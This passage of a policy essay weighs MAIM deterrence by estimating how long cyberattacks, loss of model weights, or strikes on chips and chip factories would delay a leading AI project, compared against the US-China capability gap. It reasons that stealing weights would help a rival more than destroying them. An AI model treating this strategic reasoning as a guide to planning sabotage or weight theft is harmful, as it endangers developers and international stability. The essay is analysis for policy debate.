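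*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. An off-site copy is an ordinary precaution against fire and would hardly alarm anyone, but it removes one of an attacker's milder options. An attacker who wanted to cause a long delay would then have to consider attacking the machines.

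### Destroying the machines instead

Chips are harder to replace than files, but AI companies are adding them so fast that even heavy losses fade. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows by a factor *g* each year, and an attack destroys a share *f* of it while deliveries continue as planned. Measured against the stock on the day of the attack, the country has g^t − f after *t* years. It is back to its old level when that equals 1, so

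t = ln(1 + f) / ln g

By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, somewhat slower than the fourfold growth that Epoch AI estimates. At the threefold rate, a country that lost 90% of its chips would return to its old level in about seven months, and one that lost half would take 4.4 months. If the stock only doubled each year, recovering from a 90% loss would take 11 months. The lasting delay is shorter. If a country would otherwise have tripled its chips in a year, losing 90% of them would make it reach that level just under three months late.

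The formula stops working if the attacker also destroys the factories that make the chips, because deliveries then stop. A 2026 simulation covers that case for strikes between the United States and China. It sets the amount of "effective" computing needed for a milestone such as superintelligence, counting better algorithms as extra chips. It projects each country's computing and the software progress that this computing makes possible. Then it removes chips, reruns the projection and measures how much later the country reaches the milestone.

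| Attack | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing chips once | Little delay, because new chips soon replace them |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, which shrinks once most of the chips the project needs are installed |
| Do both | A similar peak that lasts longer |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new chips | The longest delay |

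The simulated delays are roughly one to five years, but no scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The victim can recover much of the lost time. If its government gave 90% of the surviving chips to the leading company, that would nearly cancel the effect of the combined attack on chips and factories. After a weaker attack, the company might end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

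These results assume that the victim would keep racing and pay to rebuild, although investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres that a foreign state had just bombed. They also depend on an uncertain estimate of how quickly software improves. The simulation covers only attacks on computing, not attacks that also hit researchers or power stations. The attacker would need to destroy several dozen sites, many on the territory of a nuclear power. One to five years is therefore better treated as a rough scale than as a forecast, though even one year is about 17 times as long as a three-week closure.

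Spare copies would still be useful if a data centre burned down and a government moved the project onto other companies' chips. The project could continue from the saved weights. Without them, it would have to repeat its training on fewer machines.

### How far apart the leading projects are

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 are similar. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, according to Inc. Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to the article,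 the gap is expected to widen to as much as nine months as the United States tightens its controls on rented chips.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a little closer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average difference in score was 8 points, though, and Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points, so part of the disagreement between estimates comes from how people measure the gap.

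Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter adds two months to account for this, for a total gap of about nine months.

Comparisons of scores can give a very different impression. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 points for DeepSeek against 83.4 for Anthropic (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). On tests of hacking ability in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from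 third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). A percentage difference can't be compared with a delay in weeks, so the estimates in months are the relevant ones here.

The table compares the delays from earlier sections and the simulated strikes with a seven-month lead, using an assumed 14 index points of progress a year.

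| What happens to the leader | Delay | Index points | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder wipes the cluster, a daily copy survives, rebuilding takes one to three weeks | 7.5 to 21.5 days | 0.3 to 0.8 | 4% to 10% |
| Engineers find tampering after three weeks, rebuilding takes two | 35 days | 1.3 | 16% |
| No copy survives, at a random point in a 90-day run, rebuilding takes two weeks | 59 days | 2.3 | 28% |
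| No copy survives, on the last day of that run, rebuilding takes two weeks | 104 days | 4.0 | 49% |
| Simulated strikes on chips and factories | 1 to 5 years | 14 to 70 | 1.7 to 8.6 times the lead |

None of the digital attacks on a 90-day run would use up the lead. In a nine-month run, which Epoch AI expects around 2027, losing every copy of the weights on the last day would use it up, but a daily copy would prevent that. An attacker who could only close the cluster for two weeks at a time would have to do so about 15 times to use up the lead, and its own project would have to lose no time.

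The table probably overstates what an attacker would gain, because it treats one company's delay as a delay to the whole country. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model, and Epoch AI's index places the three within 1.4 points of one another. If a foreign state had stopped one of these companies for two months, the best American model would still have been almost as capable. To delay the whole country, the attacker would have to hit several companies with separate systems at about the same time.

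A rival that learns from the leader would also lose something by slowing it down. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and pick up techniques and datasets that American companies have already tried. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation recovers about half. ChinaTalk therefore expects that if American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The argument applies only partly to sabotage, since the leader's existing models would stay on sale and the follower could keep copying them.

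Stealing the weights would help such a rival much more than destroying them. A company seven months behind that stole the leader's newest finished weights would catch up with that model at once, whereas destroying every copy on the last day of a 90-day training run would gain it about three and a half months. A reader defending MAIM in a response to Wildeford and Delaney made a similar point, and counted theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between states. An intruder able to do either would have good reason to copy the files and leave the originals in place.

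### When a few weeks would matter

A delay of a few weeks could decide a race between projects that are only weeks apart. The best example is the three American models of February 2026, whose scores were within 1.4 points of each other, or about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each model is more than 10 points wide, so nobody can be sure which was ahead. A two-month delay would have put any of these companies behind the other two. However, the companies have less to gain from a cyberattack than a state does, and more to lose in court.

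The other possibility is that progress speeds up sharply. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney remark that China is only about six months behind, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that started a recursion first could leap ahead. As the reader who defended MAIM explains, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability if everyone moves faster.

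If research went ten times as fast as it does now, three weeks would bring as much progress as 30 weeks do today. That is about 8 index points, roughly the current gap between the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a month. At that speed, three weeks would bring as much progress as about seven years do today.

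A project loses far more progress from a closed cluster when its research is moving faster, but the closure doesn't necessarily change who is ahead. If the leader had a seven-month lead when its research became ten times as fast, a three-week closure would reduce the lead to a little over six months. The follower would still be more than five years behind at today's pace. The closure would be decisive only if the two projects were due to start recursive self-improvement within a few weeks of each other.

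The length of the recursion also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to interfere. A three-week closure would take up an eighth of a six-month recursion, and the attacker would have to keep finding new ways in. David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks the recursion might take only days to weeks. A single closure could then last as long as the recursion, but the attacker would first have to notice that the recursion had begun, and MIRI doubts that any state could monitor a rival closely enough to react in time.

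The index shows no sharp acceleration so far, and Epoch AI describes progress since September 2024 as linear. However, a benchmark index might not reflect a change in research speed until the resulting models came out. A state planning an attack would have to rely on espionage to judge research speed, as would a developer deciding how many days of closure it could accept. The developer could at least shorten the closure by preparing a second cluster in advance.
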